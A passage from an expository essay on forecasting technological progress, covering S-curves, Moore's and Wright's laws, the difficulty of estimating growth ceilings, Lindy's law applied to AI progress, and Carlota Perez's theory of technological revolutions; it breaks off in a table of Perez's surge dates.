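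Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW). It estimates the size of a technology's next improvement and the wait before it, using the histories of that technology and others. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including printers, car batteries and computer memory, by hiding the last five years of data and forecasting them. The errors below are medians on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 is a miss of roughly 22%. The forecasts in the last column also use information about each technology, such as its year of introduction and its number of competitors.

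| Forecast | Assumed path | Error from past performance alone | Error with added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAW | Irregular steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | Lopsided S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | Constant percentage growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

SAW had the lowest median error. More importantly, the second row shows that without the added information, predicting no change beat every smooth curve. Five years is a short test for technologies that improve in steps, since the estimated average wait between steps was over three years for 20 of the 25. Sood and colleagues' measure of performance also produces flat stretches, because they recorded the best product on sale each year, and that figure changes only when somebody launches a better one.

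Sood and colleagues' results are good evidence against using an S-curve to forecast the next five years. They are weaker evidence against Foster, because a series of steps can still form an S over several decades, and because they had no data on research spending. Without that data, a flat stretch might mean that engineers were failing to improve the technology, or that nobody was funding the work.

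Their estimates also show how differently two technologies for the same job can improve. Incandescent lighting improved by about 12% in an average step, with almost 20 years between steps, while light-emitting diodes (LEDs) improved by about 40%, with less than four years between steps. Dividing the average step, on a logarithmic scale, by the average time between steps gives long-run growth of under 1% a year for incandescent bulbs and about 9% for LEDs.

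### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It looks like the opposite of an S-curve, since the percentage growth rate stayed roughly constant for decades. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found diminishing returns behind it. They treated growth as the product of two quantities:

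$$\text{growth in chip density}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{number of researchers}$$

Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), density grew by a steady 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Because of that decline in productivity, the industry had to double its number of researchers about every ten years to maintain the same growth in density.

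These figures allow a rough estimate of how chip density would have grown with a fixed number of researchers, if productivity falls because chips become denser and not simply because time passes. Annual growth after $t$ years would be $0.35/(1+0.068t)$, slowing from 35% to about 21% after ten years and 9% after forty. A plot of the logarithm of density against time would have bent visibly by the 1980s.

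Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, objected to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as it was at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many transistors in the same area as the first did, with only 25 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't change a forecast of Moore's law, because the law is about doublings and each one needs more researchers than the last.

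The blog Nintil questions which companies Bloom and colleagues counted. Their data include research spending by firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may never have made a chip that advanced Moore's law. If so, the 18-fold figure could overstate the increase in relevant research. But Nintil notes that Intel spent by far the most of any company in the data, and Intel's research was clearly relevant. A different list of firms would probably still show an increase, but of a different size.

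### Costs that fall with production

Engineers often measure progress by cost instead of performance. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed a formula for the learning curve. If $x$ is cumulative production and $c$ is the cost of one unit, Wright's law is

$$c=Bx^{-w}$$

where $B$ sets the starting level and $w$ the speed of learning. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$, so with $w=0.32$ it cuts the cost by about 20%.

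The formula sets no minimum cost, but costs fall more slowly over time if production stays constant, because each 20% cut in cost requires another doubling of cumulative output. A factory that makes a million units a year doubles its cumulative output during its second year, but needs two more years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. Cost reductions can therefore slow because most people already own the product and sales have stopped growing. A ceiling on adoption can thus flatten the performance curve too, even when the technology is far from a physical limit.

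If cumulative production instead grows exponentially, as $x=Ae^{gt}$, the slowdown disappears:

$$c=BA^{-w}e^{-wgt}$$

With $w=0.32$ and production growing at 20% a year, the cost falls by about 6% every year. A steady percentage fall over time is a generalised form of Moore's law. Progress depends on production in Wright's model and on time in the generalised Moore's law, but both predict the same pattern of costs when production grows exponentially.

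Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and beer. For each past year, they fitted the formulas only to earlier data and checked the forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that used annual production alone did worse in short-range forecasts, which suggests that experience matters as well as economies of scale.

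Nagy and colleagues also found that forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. They forecast a 2030 price for home solar power of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of that range is nearly thirty times the bottom, even though the formula works well on average.

None of the formulas levels off, so the test did not compare Wright's law with an S-curve. The series also ran for only 10 to 39 years, and production fell much for only a few of the technologies. Steady cost declines over that time are compatible with an S-curve for each design, because the data tracked a product's function rather than one way of making it. A transistor in a modern chip has little in common with the separate transistors sold in the 1950s. A smooth cost curve for transistors therefore covers several technologies, each of which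 could have reached its own limit.

### A chain of S-curves

A simple model shows how performance can keep improving even though each technology levels off. The first generation has a performance ceiling of 10, the second 100, the third 1,000 and so on, in arbitrary units. Each generation follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of $r=0.5$ a year and reaches half its ceiling ten years after the previous one did. Buyers always choose the best generation available.

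Since each generation repeats the last one ten years later at ten times the scale, the best available performance also rises tenfold every ten years. If $m$ is the ratio between one ceiling and the next, and $T$ is the number of years between arrivals, the long-run growth rate is

$$\frac{\ln m}{T}=\frac{\ln 10}{10}\approx 0.23\ \text{a year}$$

which is a doubling every three years. The path is bumpy, because progress slows before each handover and speeds up after it, but it stays within a factor of about 1.4 of a steady exponential. The formula is the same calculation as dividing Sood and colleagues' average step by their average wait. It does not contain $r$, so as long as each generation improves faster than the overall trend, making all of them improve faster still would make the path bumpier without changing its long-run slope.

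The table compares generations arriving at regular intervals with two alternatives. In the third column, the gaps between generations lengthen from 10 years to 15, 20 and 25. In the last column, the third generation never arrives.

| Years after the first generation's midpoint | Successor every 10 years | Each wait 5 years longer | No third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
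| 20 | 500 | 99 | 99 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 924 | 100 |
| 40 | 50,000 | 999 | 100 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 9,241 | 100 |

As successors arrive later and later, the average doubling time rises from 3 years to 4.5 and then to 6. Each generation still raises the ceiling by as much and improves as quickly once it arrives, so the slowdown comes entirely from the wait for successors. Smaller jumps between ceilings would have a similar effect. If each new ceiling were only twice the last, growth would be only about 7% a year even if successors arrived on time.

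### Airspeed records

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of such a chain, in which three or four generations of aircraft engine each improved up to a limit before a better one replaced it. The first part of the record fits this well. The Wright brothers' third Flyer flew at 61 km/h in October 1905, and by 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt with a piston engine had reached 755 km/h. Propeller blades lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which the tips reach before the aircraft does. By 1989, the record for piston-engined aircraft had risen to only about 850 km/h.

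Jet aircraft have no propeller, so they could fly faster. A British Gloster Meteor flew at 975 km/h in 1945, and an American Lockheed YF-12 reached about 3,330 km/h in 1965. In July 1976, the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird set a record of 3,530 km/h for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. The record speed doubled about every nine years between 1905 and 1939 and about every 17 years between 1939 and 1976, and it has not risen since.

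Ramjets, engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air, can exceed the limit of about 3,500 km/h that Astral Codex Ten gives them in explaining the final plateau. That figure is the record set by the Blackbird, whose turbojets worked partly like ramjets at high speed. In 2004, NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic. The rocket-powered X-15 had already carried a pilot at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967.

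The evidence therefore better fits Astral Codex Ten's other explanation, that nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster aircraft. Engineers had shown that higher speeds were possible, but no government or company developed a crewed air-breathing aircraft to beat the Blackbird. Someone forecasting the record in 1976 from jet engine physics alone would have had little reason to expect it to stand for fifty years.

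### Forecasting the successor

To forecast a trend that spans several generations, an analyst must estimate when a successor will arrive and how much better it can become. The limit of the current technology only shows when a successor will be needed. In the model above, the best product on sale in year 15 scores 92 in all three scenarios, so an analyst cannot tell from its past performance which scenario will follow. The analyst can tell from the performance of the third generation, which has already reached 76 if successors arrive every ten years but only 7 if they are late. The next five years bring either a fivefold improvement or almost none.

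Real successors are harder to judge, partly because rival technologies can overtake each other more than once. Sood and colleagues report that LCD monitors first beat CRTs on resolution in 1996, but CRTs regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in CRTs and brought out a new flat-screen version after LCDs first took the lead. Samsung backed LCDs and became the world's largest LCD manufacturer, and Sony later had to seek a joint venture with Samsung to make its own LCDs.

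## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

A forecaster may be confident that growth will follow a logistic curve and still have little idea where it will stop. Suppose two products each start with 1,000 users and grow at $r = 0.5$ a year, but one has a ceiling of 100,000 users and the other a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Users with the lower ceiling (thousands) | Users with the higher ceiling (thousands) | Gap |
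|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6% |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 17% |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 46% |
| 10 | 60.0 | 129 | 116% |
| 12 | 80.3 | 288 | 258% |

At year 4 the gap is about 6%, even though one ceiling is ten times the other, because both curves are still almost exponential. This form of the logistic curve, where $N_0$ is the number of users at the start, gives the exact shortfall:

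$$N(t)=N_0e^{rt}\times\frac{K-N}{K-N_0}$$

If a product follows a logistic curve and its starting level $N_0$ is tiny compared with its ceiling $K$, its level $N$ is roughly $1-N/K$ times what pure exponential growth would have produced. A product at 7% of its ceiling is therefore only about 7% below the exponential. The data contain little evidence of the ceiling until the product has filled a good part of it.

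Even the 6% gap applies only if the forecaster already knows $r$, but in practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the same data. A curve with the higher ceiling and $r=0.486$ also starts at 1,000 users and passes through 6,900 at year 4. Between those points, the two curves differ by at most 1.3%. By year 12, the curve with the higher ceiling has reached 254,000 users, compared with 80,000 for the other.

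### Noise, error measures and symmetry

With perfect data, three readings would be enough. On a logistic curve, the difference between $1/N$ and $1/K$ shrinks by the same factor in every equal interval. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the reciprocals of three equally spaced readings, then

$$\frac{1}{K}=\frac{ac-b^2}{a+c-2b}$$

For the lower curve, the readings at years 0, 2 and 4 (1, 2.672 and 6.945 thousand) give the correct ceiling of about 100,000. If the middle reading is 1% too high, the formula gives 60,000, and if it is 1% too low, the formula gives 349,000. If it is 2% too low, there is no ceiling, because the three readings then rise faster than an exponential.

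Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if perfect data would determine it, but real data may still leave it uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that when a logistic growth curve is fitted to early and middle readings, its ceiling is identifiable but has an extremely wide confidence region.

Collecting more early data does not necessarily reveal the ceiling. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* describes a simulation that adds random errors to points from a known S-curve and refits the curve as more points arrive. Even with more than 40 points, the fitted curve is still wrong while growth is nearly linear. It matches the true curve only when the data begin to level off.

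The same early data can also give quite different ceilings, depending on how the forecaster measures the curve's errors. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data. A 5% error is 50 users when a product has 1,000 and 4,000 users when it has 80,000, so after squaring, the later error counts 6,400 times as much. The last few readings therefore dominate the fit, and one bad month at the end can look like a plateau. Fitting the logarithms instead gives equal percentage errors equal weight, which is sensible if errors grow with the number of users but not if they stay the same size.

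Theodore Modis, who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs generally place the ceiling too low, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by running several fits with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason". His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Modis replies that this was within the expected error, which is fair for a single forecast. But choosing a ceiling from several fits is partly a matter of judgement, which a statistical margin of error does not cover.

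The logistic curve is also symmetric, with growth peaking at half the ceiling, so a forecaster who sees annual growth peak when there are 37,000 users will predict a ceiling of 74,000. If adoption actually follows the asymmetric Gompertz curve, whose growth peaks at about 37% of the ceiling, the total will rise to about 100,000. Data from before the peak are a poor guide to which curve is right, since the two differ mainly after it.

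### How much of the curve is enough

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty by fitting some 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis later gave 95% confidence for the same 20% margin.

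This is more encouraging than Crozier's simulation, but a forecaster can rarely tell whether the data cover half of the curve, because that depends on the unknown ceiling. In the opening example, the product with the lower ceiling reaches its halfway point after 9.2 years and the other after 13.8. A forecaster in year 9 who assumes that the data cover half of the curve is also assuming that the ceiling is about twice the current level.

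The margin also applies only if growth is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data well but predict later data poorly unless the past data span the inflection point. Even an apparent levelling-off can mislead. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fits two logistic steps to the spread of COVID-19 in America between March and July 2020. Someone who fitted only the first step would have mistaken its top for the end of the epidemic.

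### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has repeatedly been too early in expecting the growth of solar power to level off. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the baseline scenario in the IEA's 2018 *World Energy Outlook* showed the amount of solar capacity added each year declining steadily until 2035. Installers added about 100 gigawatts in 2018 and, by industry counts, nearly 600 in 2024.

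The same thing had happened in earlier editions. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA projections with actual installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, then projected roughly constant annual additions. On a logistic curve, annual additions stop rising only at the inflection point. Read as S-curves, successive projections therefore kept moving solar power's midpoint to the current year.

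The agency did not fit logistic curves to make these projections, so they do not test the fitting methods above. The baseline, called the New Policies Scenario, also assumed only the policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it could not account for subsidies proposed later. But that does not explain the whole error. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that even the most progressive scenarios had vastly underestimated the growth of renewables, especially solar power. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so the problem was not poor forecasting in general.

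The agency's separate forecasts for renewable power also rose quickly. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the 2022 forecast was 28% higher than the 2021 forecast and 76% higher than the 2020 one. The IEA attributed the 2022 increase to new policies and to worries about energy security during the energy crisis. That is plausible, but by the same figures the agency had already raised its forecast by about 38% in 2021.

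Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the solar projections in a "hall of fame" of premature S-curves. He also includes a curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI data in early 2026 and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline leveling off soon, though it continued. He chose these cases to make a point, so they show that forecasters can keep predicting a plateau too early for years, but not how often they do.

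### Oil and the value of a known limit

Forecasters do better when they can estimate the ceiling from something other than the growth curve. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast when oil production in the United States would peak. He took geologists' estimates of the total amount of oil the country could ever produce and drew a production curve with that total as the area under it. An estimate of 150 billion barrels put the peak at about 1965, and 200 billion barrels put it at about 1970. Production peaked in 1970 and then declined for decades.

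The accuracy of Hubbert's method depended on the estimate of total recoverable oil. For the world he used 1,250 billion barrels, which gave a peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. World production passed that level in the 1960s, and in 2000 it was more than twice as high and still rising. In the United States, hydraulic fracturing later made it possible to extract oil that the old estimates had left out, and in 2018 production passed its 1970 record.

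*Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) therefore leaves out the newer methods and fits a logistic curve to the cumulative output of traditional American wells. The fit is excellent, with a margin of only 2.8% on the ceiling at 95% confidence, but the data already cover 85% of the curve. The fit also puts the midpoint in June 1976, give or take three months, although production peaked in 1970. The three-month margin applies to the position of the best-fitting symmetrical curve, not to the date of highest output. It also doesn't account for fracturing, which was the more important question for anyone estimating how much oil the country would produce.

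### Judging a trend by its age

Often nobody understands the limiting process well enough to make a forecast like Hubbert's. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander agrees that growth must end eventually and that the best forecast comes from understanding its causes. But he argues that someone who claims no such understanding should, by default, expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. This rule is known as Lindy's law.

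Alexander illustrates the rule with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive at an extraordinary moment to see one. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. AI has improved rapidly since about 2019, so the rule suggests that the trend will continue for another seven years. Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

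The calculation uses a Pareto distribution, in which long lifetimes are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. If a trend has already lasted $A$ years, the probability that it lasts at least $x$ more is

$$P(\text{at least } x \text{ more years})=\left(\frac{A}{A+x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly long lifetimes become rare. With $A=7$, $x=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the probability is 7/9, so the chance of ending within two years is $1-7/9$, or about 22%.

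Under this distribution, the median remaining life is seven years, since the formula gives one half when $x=A$. The mean is the area under the survival curve, $\int_0^\infty \frac{7}{7+x}\,dx$, which is infinite because the chance of very long lifetimes shrinks too slowly. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but his 22% is right only if "average" means the median.

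The exponent must be 2 for the mean remaining life to be seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then $1-(7/9)^2$, or about 40%, nearly double the chance when seven years is the median. The median remaining life falls to only 2.9 years. Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that either the median or the mean remaining life can always equal a thing's age, but not both.

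### Why a Pareto distribution?

Alexander himself asks what a Pareto distribution even means in the case of AI. Ord offers one justification. Suppose that a trend has the same chance $h$ of ending in every year, but nobody knows $h$, and every value from zero up to some maximum $H$ seems equally likely. Averaging over these values gives the probability that the trend survives for $t$ years:

$$S(t)=\frac{1-e^{-Ht}}{Ht}\approx\frac{1}{Ht}$$

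The approximation holds once $Ht$ is large, and it is a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. A trend's survival is evidence that its yearly chance of ending is low, because a trend with a high chance would probably have ended already. The chance does not fall as the trend ages.

This works only if $h$ could be arbitrarily close to zero. Ord shows that if $h$ certainly exceeds some minimum, the effect fades over time. Suppose a trend depends on a budget that equals 0.1% of world output and doubles every year. If world output stays about the same, the budget would reach all of it in ten years, so the trend cannot continue for longer than that, however long it has already lasted.

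Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, raises a related objection to a rule by the physicist J. Richard Gott, which gives the same 7/9 for a seven-year-old trend. Gott argued that an observer probably doesn't arrive at a special moment in a thing's life, which is also the reasoning behind Alexander's geysers. Caves replies that this holds only until the observer learns the thing's age. After that, the forecast depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last, and Gott's rule follows only from a particular prior belief that assumes no typical lifetime.

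Caves illustrated this with a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. About half could be expected to be in the first half of their lives, but that does not mean a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs older than ten that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died.

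Technologies can have time scales as obvious as a dog's lifespan. When colour television reached 90% of American households after 19 years, the age rule would have given it an even chance of growing at the same pace for another 19 years, even though few households were left to buy a set. For AI, relevant time scales include how long it takes to build data centres and how long investors can keep increasing their spending. Alexander would accept this, since he offers the rule only to people who treat AI as a black box. The rule is a reasonable reply to someone who says that the trend must end soon because all trends end, but a weak one to someone who has identified a particular limit and estimated when AI will reach it.

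### What counts as one trend?

The rule also needs a starting date, which depends on how the trend is defined. For AI, the definition changes the answer a great deal, although the forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* treats questions about definition as a shallow criticism, a matter of making a loose claim precise. Alexander's own *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists several landmarks on the way to current language models, and each could mark the start of the present trend. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years of 2026.

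| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance if the median remaining life equals the age | Chance if the mean does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| The transformer, the design behind current language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 56% |
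| Models that reason step by step before answering, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

People can date the start of the trend to 2010 if they want to predict a long future for it, or to 2024 if they are sceptical. To choose between these dates, a forecaster has to decide whether reasoning models continued the earlier progress or began a new kind. That decision requires some of the understanding that the rule was supposed to replace.

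The rule also doesn't predict how a trend will end. Alexander describes it as predicting when a trend "changes shape", which can mean speeding up as well as leveling off. On that reading, the 22% includes the chance that AI starts to improve faster, so the chance that it levels off within two years is less than 22%.

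## Perez's five technological revolutions and their two periods

Carlota Perez groups related technologies into technological revolutions. She places the microprocessor, the personal computer and the internet in one revolution, and the car, plastics and household appliances in an earlier one. In her account, an economy takes roughly half a century to absorb each revolution. Investors and speculators lead during the installation period, which ends in a crash, and industrial companies lead during the deployment period that follows.

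Perez set out the full sequence in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She defined its main concepts more precisely in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), which the Cambridge Journal of Economics published in 2010.

### From long waves to great surges

Perez started from the half-century long waves that the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev described in the 1920s without committing to a cause. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, attributed these waves to clusters of innovations, which entrepreneurs introduced with borrowed money. Perez kept Schumpeter's clusters and his pairing of the entrepreneur with the banker. But she made technology and government part of the explanation, whereas Schumpeter treated technology and institutions as outside economic theory and thought that governments should stay out of the economy except in a severe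 depression.

Perez's closest collaborator was the British economist Chris Freeman, who developed the idea of a technology system. Television, for example, created industries that made receivers and studio equipment, and it changed advertising, film and music. Perez describes a technological revolution as a system of technology systems.

Perez and Freeman at first kept close to Schumpeter's dates. In *From long waves to great surges*, Perez (2015) explains that she gave them up because of the 1920s. Schumpeter's scheme placed that decade in the downswing of a long wave, although the American economy was booming and companies were already selling many of the products that drove the growth of the 1950s. She therefore stopped defining the waves by the growth of national output and instead followed the spread of each technological revolution through the economy and society, which she calls a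 great surge.

This solved the problem of the 1920s but made the theory harder to test. Economists can check a claim about long waves against long series of output figures, but Perez describes great surges in a historical narrative built from the work of historians and the newspapers of the time.

### What makes a technological revolution

Perez sets two conditions for a technological revolution. Its technologies must depend strongly on one another, and they must be able to transform the rest of the economy. Computers and semiconductors meet the first condition because each industry is one of the other's main markets, so growth in one brings growth in the other. The second condition rules out a group of industries that grows fast without changing how other industries work.

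Each revolution has a key input, such as coal or oil, which meets four requirements. It is cheap and getting cheaper, its supply seems unlimited for the foreseeable future, almost every industry can use it, and it makes labour and equipment more productive. The input has to be cheap because a revolution spreads through millions of separate decisions. An engineer who chooses oil over coal to save money helps to spread mass production, even without meaning to. The revolution's new products can still be very expensive at first, as computers were.

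New products and new ways of making them grow around the input. Perez calls the industries that produce the input "motive branches" and those that use it most visibly "carrier branches". In the current revolution, chip makers are the motive branches, and makers of computers, software and mobile phones are the carrier branches. A revolution also brings new infrastructure, which widens the market for everyone. Before the canals, mules carried Wedgwood's pottery along uneven roads, and it often broke. Canal boats could carry it to the sea, where it could be shipped to foreign buyers.

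| Revolution | Starting event | Core country | Key input | Main infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford | Britain | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads |
| Steam and railways | 1829: test of the *Rocket* locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Britain | Coal | Railways, telegraph, postal service |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875: Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | United States and Germany, overtaking Britain | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, electrical networks |
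| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908: first Ford Model T | United States | Oil | Roads, airports, electricity in every home |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor | United States | Microchips | Digital telecommunications, internet |

Perez calls each starting event a "big bang", a breakthrough impressive enough to convince other entrepreneurs that large profits are possible. It can come long after the invention. Henry Bessemer patented his steelmaking process in 1856, 19 years before Carnegie's plant opened. Starting the third surge at the patent would shorten the second from 46 years to 27, so the length of a surge depends on a historian's judgement about which event mattered. Even with Perez's own choices, the intervals between big bangs are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. Their average is 50, but a date for the next revolution based on that average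 could easily be more than ten years out.

### How a revolution changes firms

A techno-economic paradigm is the set of methods that work best with the new technologies. It includes the choice of inputs and equipment and how managers organise a company. At first only a few firms use these methods. Others copy them because they are profitable, until managers, bankers and customers regard them as common sense.

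The electric motor changed the layout of factories. A steam engine had driven all the machines in a workshop together through shafts and belts. With a motor on each machine, a factory could run only the machines it needed, and small workshops could afford power too. Railways, the telegraph and cheap post had earlier changed companies outside manufacturing, letting British banks replace isolated local offices with national networks of branches.

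In *Technological revolutions, paradigm shifts and socio-institutional change*, Perez compares the management habits of mass production with those that go with information technology. The mass producer had a pyramid of supervisors, gave each worker a narrow task and bought equipment that could make only one product. It kept output steady and stored whatever it could not sell. In the newer kind of firm, teams with several skills organise much of their own work. The firm uses adaptable equipment and adjusts output to demand.

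Better organisation can also revive an old industry. In the early 1970s, many experts thought the car industry had matured and its future lay in a standard "world car", with engines from one country and gearboxes from another. Japanese manufacturers instead reorganised production, and firms elsewhere adopted their methods along with computers. According to Perez, the industry began improving rapidly again without a radically new kind of car.

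The example is weaker evidence that the microprocessor gave rise to the new methods, because Toyota had developed many of them in the 1950s and 1960s, before Intel announced its chip. Perez's account allows for this, since she says the methods and the chips reinforced each other, but it means a paradigm can combine ideas with separate origins.

According to Perez, public institutions usually adopt a new paradigm twenty to thirty years after firms do. A firm that keeps the old methods loses customers to competitors, but a ministry has no competitors and changes only under political pressure. In the 1960s, a government ministry's hierarchy and operating manuals closely resembled those of a large manufacturer. Companies later reorganised into looser networks, but most ministries did not. Perez uses this delay to explain why the first decades of a revolution are so turbulent, since technology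 and business are changing quickly under laws, schools and welfare systems designed for the previous revolution.

### Where the S-curve comes in

Perez uses the S-curve first for a single technology, much as Foster did. In her version, the fast phase starts once the market settles on a dominant design. The vertical axis of her diagram, "degree of maturity and deployment of potential", combines performance with adoption, although the two can change separately, as they did with hybrid corn.

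The same shape describes a technology system, except that the steps along the curve are new products rather than small improvements to one product. Household electrical appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine, and ended with the electric can opener and the electric carving knife. The later products changed daily life less, but they reached most of their buyers sooner because homes already had electricity and people were used to appliances.

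To show this acceleration, Perez cites figures from the researcher Arnulf Grübler on American cars. Air conditioning, introduced in 1954, took 24 years to reach 90% of new cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. The comparison is only weak evidence, because air conditioning was an expensive extra and every car needs tyres, so radial tyres might have spread faster in any decade.

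An economy contains thousands of technologies at different stages, and their S-curves need not add up to a surge. Suppose the growth from any one technology typically differs from its average by 50%. If 100 equally important technologies rise and fall independently, most of these differences cancel out, and total growth typically differs from its average by only $50/\sqrt{100}$, or 5%, compared with 50% if they all rise and fall together. Perez recognises this problem and argues that technologies do move together because they share infrastructure, suppliers, skills and customers. Her theory depends on these links being strong, but she gives examples of them without estimating their strength.

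Perez's curve for a whole surge also has a break in the middle, where the crash and recession slow the spread of the technology. A logistic curve grows fastest at its midpoint, so a surge looks more like two stacked S-curves than one. The vertical axis of her curve shows how far the revolution's potential has spread through the economy. This has no unit of measurement, so nobody could fit a logistic curve to it.

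Finally, Perez uses the flattening of the curve to explain when the next revolution starts. In *Finance and technical change*, Perez (2004) argues that while a revolution is still spreading, products that fit it are easier to sell than products that do not. For example, manufacturers used early transistors to make radios portable, which prolonged the life of an existing industry. Once markets fill up and improvements become small, companies still earn profits but have fewer good ways to invest them. Some of this idle money then goes to entrepreneurs whose ideas had seemed too strange a few years earlier.

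This explains why the inventions behind a revolution can exist for decades before the revolution begins, but it leaves out the role governments can play. American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits in the early 1960s, while mass production was still flourishing. Those orders helped chip makers cut costs before private investors ran short of other opportunities.

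### The four phases

Perez divides the installation period into irruption and frenzy, and the deployment period into synergy and maturity. Each period lasts about twenty to thirty years, and the turning point comes between frenzy and synergy.

**Irruption** begins with the big bang. The young firms that make the new products often get their first money from friends and family, and then from venture capitalists willing to take risks that large banks refuse. Founders, their backers, and people with the new skills gain. Workers and regions that depend on the older industries start to lose, although those industries still make up most of the economy. The phase ends when the early profits attract far more money than the new firms can use.

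During **frenzy**, investors build infrastructure much faster than customers need it and bid up the price of shares and other assets. Financial capital, meaning money that seeks quick returns and can move easily, dominates. Owners of assets become much richer, while declining industries and regions fall further behind. Perez nevertheless thinks the boom is useful. In a passage from the 2002 book quoted by Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, she calls it "a powerful force in propagating the technological revolution". Railways, for example, remain after their investors have lost their money. The phase ends when the bubble bursts.

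The **turning point** is an interval of recession and political conflict that can last from two years to more than a decade. Voters who gained little from the boom demand change, while those who did well defend the existing rules. Governments may then restrain finance and widen the market for the new products through public spending or income redistribution. In Perez's account, the recession can continue if governments fail to act, even though the technology and infrastructure are ready.

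In **synergy**, production capital takes over. This is money tied to making and selling particular goods, so its owners need long-term growth. They invest in factories and in modernising older industries, which can now use the new infrastructure cheaply. Many more people share the gains, but who they are varies by surge. In Victorian Britain they were mainly the industrial, commercial and professional classes, and after the Second World War they were the working class of the rich countries. The losers include inventors whose products do not fit the paradigm. Synergy gives way to maturity without a dramatic break as the main markets fill.

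In **maturity**, companies bring out minor products, merge with rivals and move production to where costs are lower. Banks lend idle money abroad. Large firms can stay profitable for years this way, and poorer countries may gain factories and loans. But workers in the original industrial centres lose jobs, and the foreign loans have often ended in debt crises. The phase ends as the next revolution begins, although the two can overlap for more than a decade.

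The dates below follow Perez's 2015 version of the sequence.

| Revolution | Boom before the crash | Turning point | Boom afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Canal mania in Britain | 1793–97 | The "Great British leap" |
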